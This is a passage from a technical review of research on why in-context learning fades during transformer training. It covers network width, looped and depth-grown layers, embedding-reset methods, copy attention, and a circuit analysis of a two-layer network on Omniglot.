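If the two strategies compete for room in the residual stream, a wider stream should reduce the competition. In 2023, Singh and colleagues varied the embedding size, which sets the width of the stream, and found that in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gradually in wider networks.

Wider networks might be better at in-context learning, so this result does not yet show competition. To check, Singh and colleagues trained networks of different widths on ICL-only data and, separately, on IWL-only data. The IWL-only data left the query's character out of the context, so the network had to use memory. Greater width consistently improved learning on the IWL-only data but not on the ICL-only data.

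Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, even though width helps memorization more. If the outcome depended only on which strategy developed faster, wider networks should have switched to memorization sooner. Singh and colleagues conclude that extra width mainly reduces the interference between the two strategies.

The controls make this conclusion reasonable but support it only indirectly, because they measure how well each strategy develops alone, while the claim is about how long one lasts alongside the other. In a standard transformer, increasing the embedding size also enlarges the attention and MLP layers, not just the shared stream.

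In the experiments of *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, widening the MLP layers had the opposite effect and made transformers memorize more. In the paper's model, the bias against complex solutions shrank exponentially as the MLP layers widened. The tasks were different, but the two findings are compatible because a wider residual stream gives both strategies more room, while a wider MLP layer mostly makes memorizing easier. A remedy for the fade therefore has to specify which part of the network to widen.

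Nguyen and Reddy question a different capacity explanation, that networks learn in context because they run out of room to memorize. In separate tests on 500 to 50,000 items, their MLP's errors fell fast enough to indicate that it could eventually memorize them all. But their simplified model only adds the two strategies' scores at the output, so it cannot represent the interference that Singh and colleagues propose. Nguyen and Reddy also allow that capacity could matter in other networks.

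The 2025 work on two-layer networks suggests that first-layer attention heads are another scarce resource. The strategies competed for these heads, which attended either to the previous item or to their own position. A wider residual stream would not necessarily resolve that conflict.

### Growing and looping layers

Kapl and colleagues kept the width at 64 and changed how the network gets its depth. They compared ordinary transformers, which they call dense, with two designs that reuse layers. The same group's earlier paper, *From Growing to Looping* (2026), defines both. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times in each pass, and these repetitions share weights throughout training. A depth-grown model starts shallow and gets deeper during training by copying layers from its middle. After each copying step, the copies train separately.

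In the Omniglot experiments, published in October 2026, the looped network applied its stack of four layers three times. The grown network started with four layers and expanded to eight at step 50,000 and 12 at step 100,000. Both growth steps copied the middle four layers, so the final network had three layers derived from each original layer, arranged in the same order in which the looped network applies its four layers.

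Kapl and colleagues trained each design on bursty sequences with fixed labels, from four random starting points, for 40 million steps without weight decay. They tested ICL on ten characters held out of training and IWL on the 1,613 training characters.

| Network | Separate layers | Layers applied per pass | In-context learning retained | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 12 layers | 12 | 12 | least | most |
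| Dense, 4 layers | 4 | 4 | similar to the grown network | similar to the grown network |
| Grown from 4 to 12 | 12 after growth | 12 | more than the 12-layer dense network | less than the 12-layer dense network |
| Looped, 4 layers three times | 4 | 12 | similar to the grown network | clearly less than the grown network |

The paper shows these results as curves averaged over the four runs and gives no final accuracies in its text, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

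In a second experiment, Kapl and colleagues trained eight networks of each design on ICL-only data for a million steps. The looped, grown and four-layer networks learned the task earlier than the 12-layer dense network, but all of them were close to 100% by the end. The 12-layer dense network is therefore fully capable of in-context learning, but it learns it more slowly and retains less of it when it can also rely on memory.

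### Why reusing layers might favour context

Kapl and colleagues suggest that reusing computations makes the in-context solution harder to displace. Growing the network copies computations it learned early, when it relied on context, and looping applies the same computations repeatedly.

Their work on language models supports the part about copying. In a 36-layer model grown from four layers, they took the 12 attention heads that behaved most like induction heads and traced them back through training. All 12 descended from four heads in the original network, and ten of them came from two of those four. Disabling a larger share of the induction heads also hurt the grown and looped models more than the dense one, both on tasks with examples in the prompt and in predicting later words. But each language model was trained only once, and these experiments did not test whether in-context learning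 fades.

The four-layer dense network's results on Omniglot are a problem for this explanation. That network had no copied or repeated layers, yet it kept about as much in-context learning as the grown network did, so extra copies of an early circuit were evidently not necessary. The grown network may have inherited its balance of strategies from when it was shallow, as Kapl and colleagues also suggest. If so, that balance persisted even though the network had all 12 layers for 99.75% of its training.

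The looped network showed less in-weights learning than the four-layer dense network, even though its transformer had as many separate layers, so having fewer weights cannot fully explain the difference. Sharing weights across depths may itself interfere with memorizing, since any change that helps store a label at one depth also alters the computation at the other two. But the looped network did not keep noticeably more in-context learning than the grown one, so weaker memorizing does not necessarily make in-context learning last longer.

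An earlier start could also help, because in Nguyen and Reddy's model in-context learning slows memorizing once it has developed. But in the second experiment all designs had nearly mastered the task within a million steps, and the comparison with fixed labels lasted 40 times as long. A brief head start would explain the later difference only if it had a lasting effect on how the network developed.

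The runs were too short to show that reusing layers makes in-context learning persist. They lasted 40 million steps, somewhat less than the longest runs of 2023, and the in-context scores were still gradually declining. With more training, the slower decline might level off above chance or eventually reach it. Kapl and colleagues also used no weight decay, so we don't know whether reusing layers would add to the benefit of weight decay, or would allow a weaker penalty that leaves more in-weights learning intact.

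## Resetting word embeddings to preserve or induce in-context learning

Anand and colleagues changed the embeddings through which words enter the network, whereas weight penalties and repeated layers change how the network processes its input afterward. A language model stores part of what it has memorized about a word in that word's embedding. If training keeps replacing the embeddings with random vectors, the network cannot rely on anything stored there and has to use the context.

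### In-context learning on words without a learned meaning

A reader who has never seen the word "gluck" can still tell that it is a noun in the sentence "the gluck is wug". Anand and colleagues call the equivalent ability in a network structural in-context learning. To test for it, they replace the embeddings of one or more words with random vectors in a task that can be solved from context, then check whether the network still succeeds. Conditional in-context learning is success on the same kind of task with the original embeddings, and a network can have it without having structural in-context learning.

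The structural test is stricter than the usual ICL test on Omniglot, even when that test uses new characters. The image encoder has learned to process pen strokes, so its embedding of a new character partly resembles those of familiar characters. The random vectors in the structural test have no such connection to what the network has learned. "Glitch tokens", which hardly occur in the training text, are a similar case in language models. Some otherwise capable models respond bizarrely when asked to repeat one.

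### An early peak in BERT and Pythia

Anand and colleagues first looked for structural in-context learning in the MultiBERTs, a set of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training. These models learn by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. The researchers gave them sentences of the form "The dog is happy" and examined whether their internal vectors distinguished the noun from the adjective. They used five sets of sentences:

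- common nouns and adjectives in their proper places
- rare nouns and adjectives in their proper places
- common words with the noun and adjective swapped, as in "The happy is dog"
- rare words swapped in the same way
- random embeddings in both places

For each checkpoint and layer, they trained a probe, a single linear layer that classifies a vector as noun or adjective. They trained it on ordinary sentences and then used it to classify the words in the test sentences. On random embeddings, its accuracy at layer 7 rose sharply early in training and fell to chance by the end. Peak accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

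The models also came to rely less on context for familiar words. Early on, a probe at layer 7, which can use context, did better than a probe on the bare embeddings. This advantage shrank during training, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones. In the swapped sentences, the probe increasingly classified "happy" as an adjective even when it was in a noun's position.

The model may still encode a word's position in the sentence even though the probe falls to chance on random embeddings, because the probe was trained on real words. Once the embeddings of real nouns and adjectives differ, the probe can rely on that difference, and it will then fail on random embeddings even if the model still encodes position.

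The check on Pythia-1.4B avoids this problem by using the model's own predictions. Pythia is an openly released language model that predicts text from left to right. Anand and colleagues gave its checkpoints this syllogism to complete:

All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …

The score compares the probability of the right answer, Z, with that of Y. When all three terms were ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. When X had an unseen embedding, accuracy spiked early and then fell below chance.

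A model that scores below chance can still be using the context, since both possible answers appear there. An induction head that matched "all X are" with its first occurrence would copy Y, which is wrong in this task. So the later Pythia checkpoints may have been copying too literally when the prompt contained an unfamiliar word. The result is good evidence that a particular kind of reasoning appeared and then faded, but weaker evidence that in-context learning in general did.

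### The same decline in small networks

Anand and colleagues then built a task in which they could control the word statistics. A six-layer network sees a noun, an adjective and the word "is" in one of two orders, followed by a query word. It has to fill in three hidden positions:

| Sentence | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| dog is happy | dog | happy dog dog |
| is happy dog | dog | happy dog dog |
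| dog is happy | happy | happy happy happy |

The adjective always comes right after "is", so the network can use context to tell which word is which. It could also memorize each word's part of speech, but 10% of the words can be either, so a network that relies only on memory can reach at most 95% accuracy. Without this ambiguity, no in-context solution emerged.

Under ordinary training, accuracy on random embeddings peaked early and then dropped to zero, whatever the distribution of word frequencies. But most of the networks still followed the context to some extent when familiar nouns and adjectives were swapped. In-context learning disappeared entirely only on highly skewed data, with a Zipf exponent of 1.5.

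In most cases, then, the structural form faded while the conditional form survived. On Omniglot, in-context learning fades for familiar characters too. A remedy for one kind of fading may not work for the other.

Structural in-context learning probably disappeared because the rest of the network came to depend on information that a random embedding lacks. After ordinary training, the embeddings formed separate clusters for nouns and adjectives, far from where random vectors lie. A linear probe on the embeddings alone began to tell the two apart at the same time as structural in-context learning disappeared.

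### Active, temporary and probabilistic forgetting

The idea of resetting embeddings came from work on adapting language models to new languages. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) reset the embeddings of an English model every 1,000 updates. The loss jumped after each reset, and the model then recovered. They wanted a model that could later learn the words of another language from little text. With 5 million tokens per language, average accuracy on a test of logical inference in other languages rose from 53.3% to 62.7%, while accuracy in English fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.1%.

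Anand and colleagues adopted this procedure, called active forgetting, to preserve structural in-context learning:

1. Train the whole network normally for k steps.
2. Replace all the embeddings with new random vectors, leaving the other weights alone.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

They tried k = 100, 1,000 and 5,000 and settled on 1,000. Whatever the network stores in its embeddings therefore lasts at most 1,000 steps, while the rest of the network keeps learning. The network also regularly encounters random embeddings during training. The drawback is that its embeddings can never hold lasting knowledge of individual words.

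Temporary forgetting is meant to avoid this drawback. It applies the same resets, but only for the first N steps, where N is much larger than k. After that, the embeddings train normally and can store information about words. If N is too small, structural in-context learning survives in only some runs. If N is too large, the network behaves as it does under active forgetting and hardly memorizes. Anand and colleagues had to search for values of k and N that worked on each dataset.

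For a model that has already finished training, they devised a probabilistic version:

1. In each batch of text, give about 10% of the tokens random embeddings.
2. Update the model on its usual task of predicting the next token.
3. Restore all the embeddings to their original values before the next batch.

Training leaves the model's learned embeddings unchanged and updates only its other weights, which must adapt to words that carry no stored information.

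### Results for common, rare and unseen words

The benefits were largest on skewed data, where some words hardly ever appear. The table summarizes the results for 10,000 words and a Zipf exponent of 1.5.

| Training | Common words | Rarest words | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | accurate, from memory | near zero | near zero |
| Ordinary, with ten times the weight decay | little change | little change | little change |
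| Active forgetting | accurate, from context | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| Temporary forgetting | accurate, mostly from memory | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

Ordinary training fails on the rarest words, but they contribute too little to overall accuracy for the failure to show. The embeddings of rare words have had few updates, so they are still close to random. A network that can handle random embeddings can therefore handle rare words too.

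Anand and colleagues strengthened regularization by raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 and saw little or no effect on rare and unseen words, although L2 regularization had kept in-context learning from fading on Omniglot. Two values are too few to rule the method out, given how narrow the useful range was on Omniglot. But there is also reason to expect it to fail, because a penalty discourages memorizing without exposing the network to unfamiliar embeddings.

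The researchers repeated the experiments with a four-layer network that reads from left to right, on a version of the 2022 image task that used 1,600 tokens instead of drawings. Structural in-context learning disappeared abruptly in every setting where in-context learning had arisen, while the conditional form remained. Active forgetting preserved the structural form but eliminated in-weights learning. Temporary forgetting, which reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps, preserved the structural form and about 90% of the in-weights learning on common tokens.

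This is the resetting experiment closest to the Omniglot setting, but it does not show whether resets would stop the fade there. Some tokens in this version had changeable labels, which kept the context useful to the network throughout training, and conditional in-context learning did not fade in the first place. With images, the equivalent of resetting the embeddings would be resetting the image encoder, which Anand and colleagues did not try.

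The term "structural" also overstates what the networks achieved. They stopped relying on what each embedding stood for, but only within a familiar range of vectors. After active or temporary forgetting, they handled random vectors drawn from the distribution used for the resets, but they did not generalize reliably to other distributions. They had some success with a normal distribution whose mean and spread were much larger.

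### Fine-tuning GPT-2

Active and temporary forgetting begin at the start of training, so they are ways to prevent in-context learning from fading. Anand and colleagues applied only the probabilistic version to a finished model, GPT-2 large, an older language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on sentences from Wikipedia and tested it on the syllogisms.

| Syllogism | Before fine-tuning | After probabilistic forgetting |
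|---|---|---|
| All terms are familiar letters | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| X has an unseen embedding | 0.02 | 0.927 |

As a control, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same text without random embeddings. Accuracy with an unseen X stayed well below chance, so additional training on Wikipedia does not explain the improvement. The model is also unlikely to have learned the syllogism from the fine-tuning text, which was ordinary encyclopedia sentences. GPT-2 could already complete the syllogism with familiar letters, and fine-tuning with random embeddings enabled it to do so when one term was unfamiliar.

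The test is narrow, however, because only X was unseen. GPT-2 had to match the two occurrences of X and follow the link through Y, but the right answer was always a familiar letter, so it never had to output an unseen token.

### Revived or newly taught?

Anand and colleagues tested no earlier GPT-2 checkpoint, so their results don't show whether GPT-2 regained an ability or acquired a new one. The argument that it regained the ability relies on Pythia, which passed the same test early in training and later failed it. GPT-2 has a broadly similar design and may have gone through the same stages. But the two models differ in training data and training length, and GPT-2's score with an unseen X was even lower than that of the final Pythia model.

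The fine-tuning may have been short because something useful remained in the weights. Luo and colleagues provide some support for this. They pretrained a transformer on two languages and then fine-tuned it on one, and its representations of the dropped language lasted long after it stopped using that language. They found the same pattern with an artificial grammar.

However, the quick improvement has a simpler explanation. GPT-2 could already do the reasoning needed for the syllogism, and the fine-tuning gave it direct practice with random embeddings. Learning to tolerate them might take 2,000 steps whether or not the model had tolerated them before. The ordinary fine-tuning run cannot settle this, because it shows only that practice with random embeddings was necessary. Settling it would require a comparison with a model that is equally good at language but never had the ability.

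Pythia would be a better subject than GPT-2 because its checkpoints record both the rise and the fall of structural in-context learning. Applying probabilistic forgetting to a late checkpoint would test whether the lost ability can return. Showing that the model had reused remnants of the earlier ability would be harder, because every language model of comparable skill may have passed through the same early peak. For now, the GPT-2 result is best read as evidence that fine-tuning can induce structural in-context learning in a trained model, but it does not yet show that a lost ability came back.

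### Logic problems that require copying

A later study, *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026), used a harder task, in which the network has to write unfamiliar symbols as well as read them. The researchers trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems made of facts ("A") and rules ("If A then B"). Given a query such as "B?", the network applies the rules one at a time, writes down each new fact, and then answers yes or no. Each problem contains 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules. The researchers kept 100 of the vocabulary's tokens out of training and used them as symbols in the tests.

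Standard transformers failed even when the query was the only unseen symbol. They had learned never to output the unused tokens, so in their reasoning they skipped the unseen symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. Most of their errors were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

Lazić and colleagues therefore added a mechanism called copy attention. A copy head takes the original embedding of the token it attends to and adds it to the final vector, whereas an ordinary attention head transforms the information it moves, and later layers change it further. Because these networks use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, the copied embedding directly raises that token's score, even if the network has never produced the token.

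The researchers combined both designs with different treatments of the embeddings and with training sets of 150 to 9,600 symbols:

| Embeddings | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | fails on unseen symbols | handles an unseen query if trained on enough symbols; fails if all symbols are unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | succeeds | succeeds, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
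| Reset throughout training | succeeds if trained on enough symbols | succeeds |
| Reset only for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | collapses once the resets stop | succeeds except with the fewest training symbols |

Temporary forgetting alone failed in this task, as the standard transformer did not keep treating symbols abstractly after the early resets ended. Freezing the embeddings worked better but is hardly practical for a general language model. When Lazić and colleagues froze the embeddings of small models trained on web text, the models predicted that text considerably worse.

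In-context learning was transient here too. With copy attention and normally trained embeddings, the networks trained on 600, 2,400 and 9,600 symbols all learned early to copy an unseen query into their reasoning. Only the network with 9,600 symbols still did so at the end of training. Having more classes helped in a similar way on Omniglot.

### Why unseen tokens become indistinguishable

Lazić and colleagues trace part of the failure to the tokens' unembedding vectors. During training, the vectors of unused tokens became nearly identical, and a network cannot reason about two unseen symbols that it can hardly distinguish.

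The gradient for a single unembedding helps to explain this. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, write it as

∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1[t = y]) h

where w_t is the unembedding of token t, p_t is the probability the model gives that token, and h is the model's final vector. The bracketed term is 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, it is always 0, so every update pushes w_t away from h. All unused tokens are pushed in much the same directions and end up close together.

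For plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty, Lazić and colleagues prove that the distance between two such unembeddings changes at each step by a factor of at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the penalty, r a limit on the length of h, and p the highest probability the model gives to either token. Once r²p is smaller than λ, the two vectors move closer together at every step.

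The penalty alone cannot explain the collapse in their experiments. With λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of at most 0.0001, it would shrink the distance by no more than about 0.5% over 50,000 steps. Even with no penalty, the unused tokens became more alike than the used ones. The optimizer is a more likely cause. Han and colleagues show that Adam, the standard method for training transformers, scales up small gradients that keep pointing the same way until they produce full-sized updates. Still, a stronger penalty made the collapse worse, which is another reason not to expect weight decay to help with unseen tokens.

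The collapse may also help reconcile the two studies of temporary forgetting. Lazić and colleagues suggest that Anand and colleagues did not consider tasks that require copying, but the noun-and-adjective task requires the network to output randomly embedded words. The source of the unseen words may be a more important difference. Anand and colleagues inserted fresh random vectors at test time, which could not have collapsed during training. Lazić and colleagues used tokens that had always been in the vocabulary and whose vectors had drifted together after the resets stopped. Their problems also contained many more symbols to distinguish.

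Released language models show signs of the same collapse. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the version with 1 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of these reserved tokens is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The effect is weaker in the larger versions. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it reached 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps when they were reserved tokens.

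That tenfold difference makes relearning speed harder to use as a sign of what survives in a network. The model was the same in both cases, so any circuits it had for in-context reasoning were too. Relearning can be slow because the embeddings are poor, even when the circuit that uses them is intact.

Repairing the embeddings afterwards may not be enough either. Han and colleagues studied language models that lose skill on their old kinds of text while training on new text, and traced much of the loss to the unembeddings of tokens that are rare in the new text. Slowing the updates to those unembeddings during training prevented 39% to 68% of the loss in seven of eight settings. Editing the same vectors after training recovered less than 5%. Knowing where the damage occurred therefore helped them prevent it but not reverse it, although they measured general prediction loss and not in-context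 learning.

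## What replaced in-context learning in a two-layer network, and which parts survived

Restoring in-context learning requires repairing whatever changed as it faded, which is hard to identify in a 12-layer network with MLP layers. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the fade in a network with only two attention layers, so they could examine every head. They identified the strategy that replaced in-context learning and found that it uses much of the old in-context circuit.

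### A smaller network with the same fade

The network has eight attention heads in each layer, 64-dimensional embeddings and no MLP layers. A frozen image encoder, pretrained on photographs, turns each drawing into a vector. Singh and colleagues trained on 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. They cut the context from eight labelled exemplars to two, so a sequence has five positions: a drawing, its label, another drawing, its label, and the query. The sequences are still bursty, and the labels stay fixed throughout training.

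The fade appeared in all six runs with different random seeds. The order of the data made almost no difference, while the starting weights affected the timing but not the overall course.

The two-layer network developed in-context learning only when it learned a separate vector for each position, and not with two other common ways of representing positions. Larger networks can develop it without learned position vectors. Singh and colleagues suspect that without these vectors, previous-token heads are too hard for the small network's first layer to learn.

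The number of classes also mattered. With 1,600 classes of 20 drawings, in-context learning rose and fell without becoming the dominant strategy. With 1,600 classes of five drawings, it did not appear.

### Context-constrained in-weights learning

After the fade, the network outputs whichever label in the context its weights associate with the query. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It does not use information about which drawing the right label is paired with in the context.

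The CIWL test is the copy-available test from 2023 with two labelled exemplars in the context instead of eight. If X has the label 23 in training, a test sequence could be A 23, B 1, then the query X. On this test, the ICL test and the flip test, only the scores for the two labels in the context count, so guessing gives one half. On the IWL test, the network has to pick the right label out of all 12,800. A network that followed one strategy perfectly would score as follows:

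| Strategy | ICL test | CIWL test | IWL test | Flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 1 | 1/2 | chance | 1 |
| CIWL | 1/2 | 1 | chance | 0 |
| Pure in-weights learning | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pure in-weights learning would produce a high score on the CIWL test too, so identifying CIWL also requires an IWL score near chance.

After the fade, the network still uses the context but no longer uses the pairing of drawings with labels. Researchers make a related distinction in language models between task learning, in which a model learns a new mapping from the examples in its prompt, and task recognition, in which the examples only indicate which familiar task to perform. Singh and colleagues suggest that CIWL may help explain task recognition, since it also uses the context to select from what the weights already store. They did not test this in a language model.

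### The handover between 3 million and 20 million sequences

Singh and colleagues divide the training run into four stages:

1. The heads in the second layer form, and the scores leave their initial plateau.
2. In-context learning dominates, and the flip score reaches its peak.
3. The two strategies are equally strong, and the flip score passes one half on its way down.
4. CIWL dominates. The flip score is close to 0 and the CIWL score close to 1.

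Both strategies are present from about 3 to 20 million training sequences, or roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000 at 32 sequences per step. The flip score of one half in the third stage reflects a balance between them rather than guessing, because the network scores above chance on both the ICL and CIWL tests during this period.

A checkpoint from late in the handover can still pass the ICL test, so a demonstration of revival should start from a later checkpoint, where the ICL score has also fallen to chance.

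Pure in-weights learning (IWL) contributed almost nothing. Singh and colleagues extended the run to 16 times its original length, and accuracy on the IWL test was still only 0.08%. Chance is about 0.008%, so the network may have learned a little this way, though the researchers say the difference could be noise.

To look for that trace, the researchers disabled all the attention heads, which left only the direct path from the query's embedding to the output. Accuracy on the CIWL test fell from 98.74% to 62.46%. The network could no longer read the context, so the remaining 12 points above chance must come from stored associations. This is compatible with the tiny IWL score, because a slight tendency to rate the right label above a random alternative raises accuracy when there are only two labels to choose from, but will hardly ever put the right label first among 12,800. When the researchers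 instead removed the direct path and kept the attention heads working as before, accuracy was still 96.72%, so the heads account for nearly all of the network's performance on CIWL.

The first author's doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh, 2025), attributes both this weakness and the low IWL scores of the 12-layer networks to the training data, where the right label is always in the context. A low IWL score therefore does not mean that a network has stored few associations.

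### How the second layer finds and copies the label

CIWL depends on a pattern that Elhage and colleagues named a skip-trigram:

… label … query → label

A head that implements this strategy attends from the query to a particular label earlier in the sequence and copies that label to the output. It differs from an induction head only in that it chooses the label that accompanied the query's character in training, rather than the label of a matching drawing in the context.

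By the end of training, each of the eight heads in the second layer directed, on average, most of its attention from the query's position to the label that belonged to the query in training. This happened whether that label was in the second or fourth position, and whichever drawing it accompanied. Singh and colleagues saw the same tendency on training, CIWL and flip sequences.

Attention alone does not prove that a head affects the answer, so the researchers also let one second-layer head at a time act on the output and set by hand how it divided its attention between the right and the wrong label. Over 5,000 CIWL sequences, the network's answers followed this division almost perfectly, so each head copies whichever label it attends to.

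The heads in the first layer affect the answer mainly through the second layer. When Singh and colleagues removed these heads' direct contribution to the output, accuracy on the CIWL test fell only from 98.7% to 98.5%. When they removed the first layer's output altogether, so that the second layer could not use it either, accuracy dropped sharply.

### What the second layer takes from the first

An attention head uses three kinds of vector, and the first layer can influence each of them. The query vector q comes from the position the head writes to, which here is the position of the query drawing. Each position j that the head can read supplies a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The head compares q with each key to get match scores, which the softmax turns into attention weights. It then outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. So q and the keys determine where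 the head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to one of the three at a time, leaving the other two intact. They measured the fully trained network's accuracy on the CIWL test, where chance is 50%.

| First-layer contribution removed from | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 98.7% | 100% |
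| query vectors | 95.4% | 93% |
| values | 59.3% | 19% |
| keys | 57.5% | 15% |

The second layer thus depends on the first mainly for information about the labels in the context, and depends on it little for processing the query.

The two-layer network's final strategy, CIWL, depends on its first layer, which is puzzling because CIWL doesn't require two layers. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the same bursty data, and it learned CIWL just as well, with heads that attended to the right label and copied it. It never developed in-context learning, as expected, because a single layer can't form a two-layer induction circuit.

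The second-layer heads in induction circuits also depend on keys and values that the first layer has modified, so the researchers asked whether the two strategies use the same parts.

### The first layer switches, and the second carries on

While in-context learning dominates, some first-layer heads act as previous-token heads. As in-context learning fades, these heads shift to attending to the current token, so at a label they attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. The current and previous tokens together receive most of the first-layer heads' attention at label positions. Singh and colleagues found similar attention patterns on training data and on the test sequences, which indicates that the heads don't switch roles depending on the type of sequence.

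They suggest how this one change could turn in-context learning into CIWL. A head that attends to a label may translate the label into a typical embedding of the character it belongs to. The label's position would still hold a record of a character, but that record would come from the weights instead of the context. The second layer could keep comparing the query with these records and copying the label whose record matches best.

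In the flip test, for example, X has the label 23 and Y has 24 in training, but the sequence is X 24 Y 23 X.

| Period | Record at the position of 24 | Record at the position of 23 | Match for X | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning dominates | X, from the drawing before it | Y, from the drawing before it | position of 24 | 24 |
| CIWL dominates | Y, as stored in the weights | X, as stored in the weights | position of 23 | 23 |

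The second layer performs the same operation in both rows. This would also explain the ablation results, since the first layer's contribution to the keys would contain the record the second layer uses for matching. But Singh and colleagues have not confirmed that the first layer produces typical embeddings of characters. They say this is hard to verify directly, partly because the information may be spread across several heads.

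The evidence that previous-token heads matter for in-context learning is firmer. In the main run, these were heads 1, 4 and 7 of the first layer, and disabling all three in checkpoints from around the peak reduced the ICL score to chance. But when the researchers trained again from the same starting weights with those heads disabled throughout, in-context learning emerged only slightly later and faded a little more slowly, so other heads must have taken over their role.

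*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to track the training of a simplified two-layer network on an in-context task. Three of them grow large, one for each part of the induction circuit: attention to the previous item, matching and copying. Removing the other 16 slightly sped up the circuit's formation. In these terms, when in-context learning fades, the network loses attention to the previous item but keeps matching and copying. In his thesis, Singh also counts two of the circuit's three parts as shared by in-context learning and the strategy that replaces it.

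### Swapping halves of the network between checkpoints

The attention patterns suggest that the first layer changed and the second did not, but they cannot show whether that change was enough to cause the fade. To test this, Singh and colleagues split the network into two halves and built hybrid networks from checkpoints of a single training run. The first half contains the embeddings and the first attention layer, and the second contains the second attention layer and the unembedding.

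For one test, they replaced the second half of every checkpoint with the second half from the end of training. After the initial plateau, these hybrids behaved almost exactly like the original checkpoints on all the tests. In-context learning rose and faded at about the same times, even though the hybrids' second half came from a network that had long since switched to CIWL.

In the other test, the researchers saved the first half of the network from one moment in training and put it into all the later checkpoints. The scores hardly changed across those checkpoints. Singh and colleagues write in their conference slides that the patched checkpoints act like the earlier point in training. When the first half came from the in-context period, the network kept answering from context, however much further the second half had trained.

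| First half from | Second half from | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| in-context period | in-context period | in-context learning |
| in-context period | end of training | in-context learning |
| end of training | end of training | CIWL |

The hybrid in the middle row behaves like a faded network that has regained in-context learning, but half of its weights come from before the fade, so the experimenter has supplied the missing part. The swap shows that the matching and copying in the second layer still work after the fade. It does not show that a faded network can rebuild that part through further training, which is why Singh and colleagues also ran retraining experiments with frozen layers.

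The swap is of limited practical use because anyone who has kept a checkpoint from the in-context period could use that checkpoint instead. The swap also works without adjustment because both halves come from the same run, so the second layer can use the first layer's output. Halves from two separately trained networks would probably not work together, since nothing would make them encode their records in the same way.

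The tests also don't fully establish where the change occurred. The first half of the network includes the embeddings, so changes in the label embeddings could have contributed to the fade along with the changes in attention. Disabling heads 1, 4 and 7 shows that they are necessary for in-context learning, but showing that they account for the whole difference would have required swapping the first attention layer alone. Neither test combined a late first half with a second half from the in-context period, which would have shown whether the early second layer could already support CIWL at full strength.

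Singh points out in his thesis that results from checkpoints can mislead in another way. In the 2024 study of induction circuits, the copying step appeared to develop abruptly when measured on saved checkpoints, although it developed smoothly in the runs where the other parts were ready-made. Testing a saved checkpoint shows what its weights can do at that moment, but not why they developed that way. The swap tests don't need to explain that development, since they only test what each half does.

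### In what sense the induction heads survived

The swap tests show that the weights of the second layer's induction heads could still perform in-context learning at the end of training, even though their attention had changed. On flip sequences, these heads first attended mainly to the label that the context supports, and by the end of training they attended mainly to the other one. They shifted because the first layer now wrote different information at the label positions. Attention patterns alone are therefore unreliable evidence that a component is gone, because a head can behave differently when only its input has changed.

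The second-layer heads remain essential to the network's answers because CIWL works through them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes the induction head's role as diminished during the fade because a memorizing solution does not need it. This is right about the complete induction circuit, but not about the second-layer heads.

CIWL uses the second layer all the time, which is probably why that layer survives in the normal run, but CIWL does not need anything from an earlier in-context circuit. In a separate run, Singh and colleagues prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, which blocked in-context learning from the start, and CIWL still developed at much the same pace.

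The prospect of reviving in-context learning is different in the two-layer network than in Bryan Chan and colleagues' gated model, because the two-layer network has no complete in-context predictor left to switch back on. The part that survives is in continuous use, so training maintains it but could also gradually adapt it to CIWL alone. The swap tests showed no sign of such adaptation by the end of the main run.

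### Fading without MLP layers

In 2023, Singh and colleagues located the strategy that competes with in-context learning mainly in the MLP layers. But in-context learning also fades in the two-layer network, which has no MLP layers, so attention heads and embeddings can store enough associations to displace it.

This limits the earlier account but does not refute it for larger networks. Singh and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with MLP layers. With 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each, the results were similar to those from networks without MLP layers. With 1,600 classes of five drawings each, the networks with MLP layers showed much more pure in-weights learning. MLP layers thus seem to help a network recall a label that is absent from the context, while CIWL can occur without them.

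In one of these runs, on 12,800 classes of five drawings, in-context learning faded in the network with MLP layers, then unexpectedly returned as training continued on the same data. It did not return in the matching run without MLP layers. This appears to be a spontaneous recovery, but Singh and colleagues did not investigate its cause. They concentrated on attention-only networks partly because this behaviour made it hard to tell which strategy would dominate in the long run. The result is at least a reason not to assume that a network has reached its final state once its in-context learning has faded.

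It is also unclear how far the two-layer circuit explains the fade in other networks. In-context learning fades in some one-layer transformers that never form induction heads, so a change from previous-token heads to self-attending heads cannot be the cause in every case. The explanation is plausible for the 12-layer Omniglot networks, since their scores on the copy-available test also pointed to CIWL, but the researchers did not do the same circuit analysis on them.

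### Thousands of associations in eight heads

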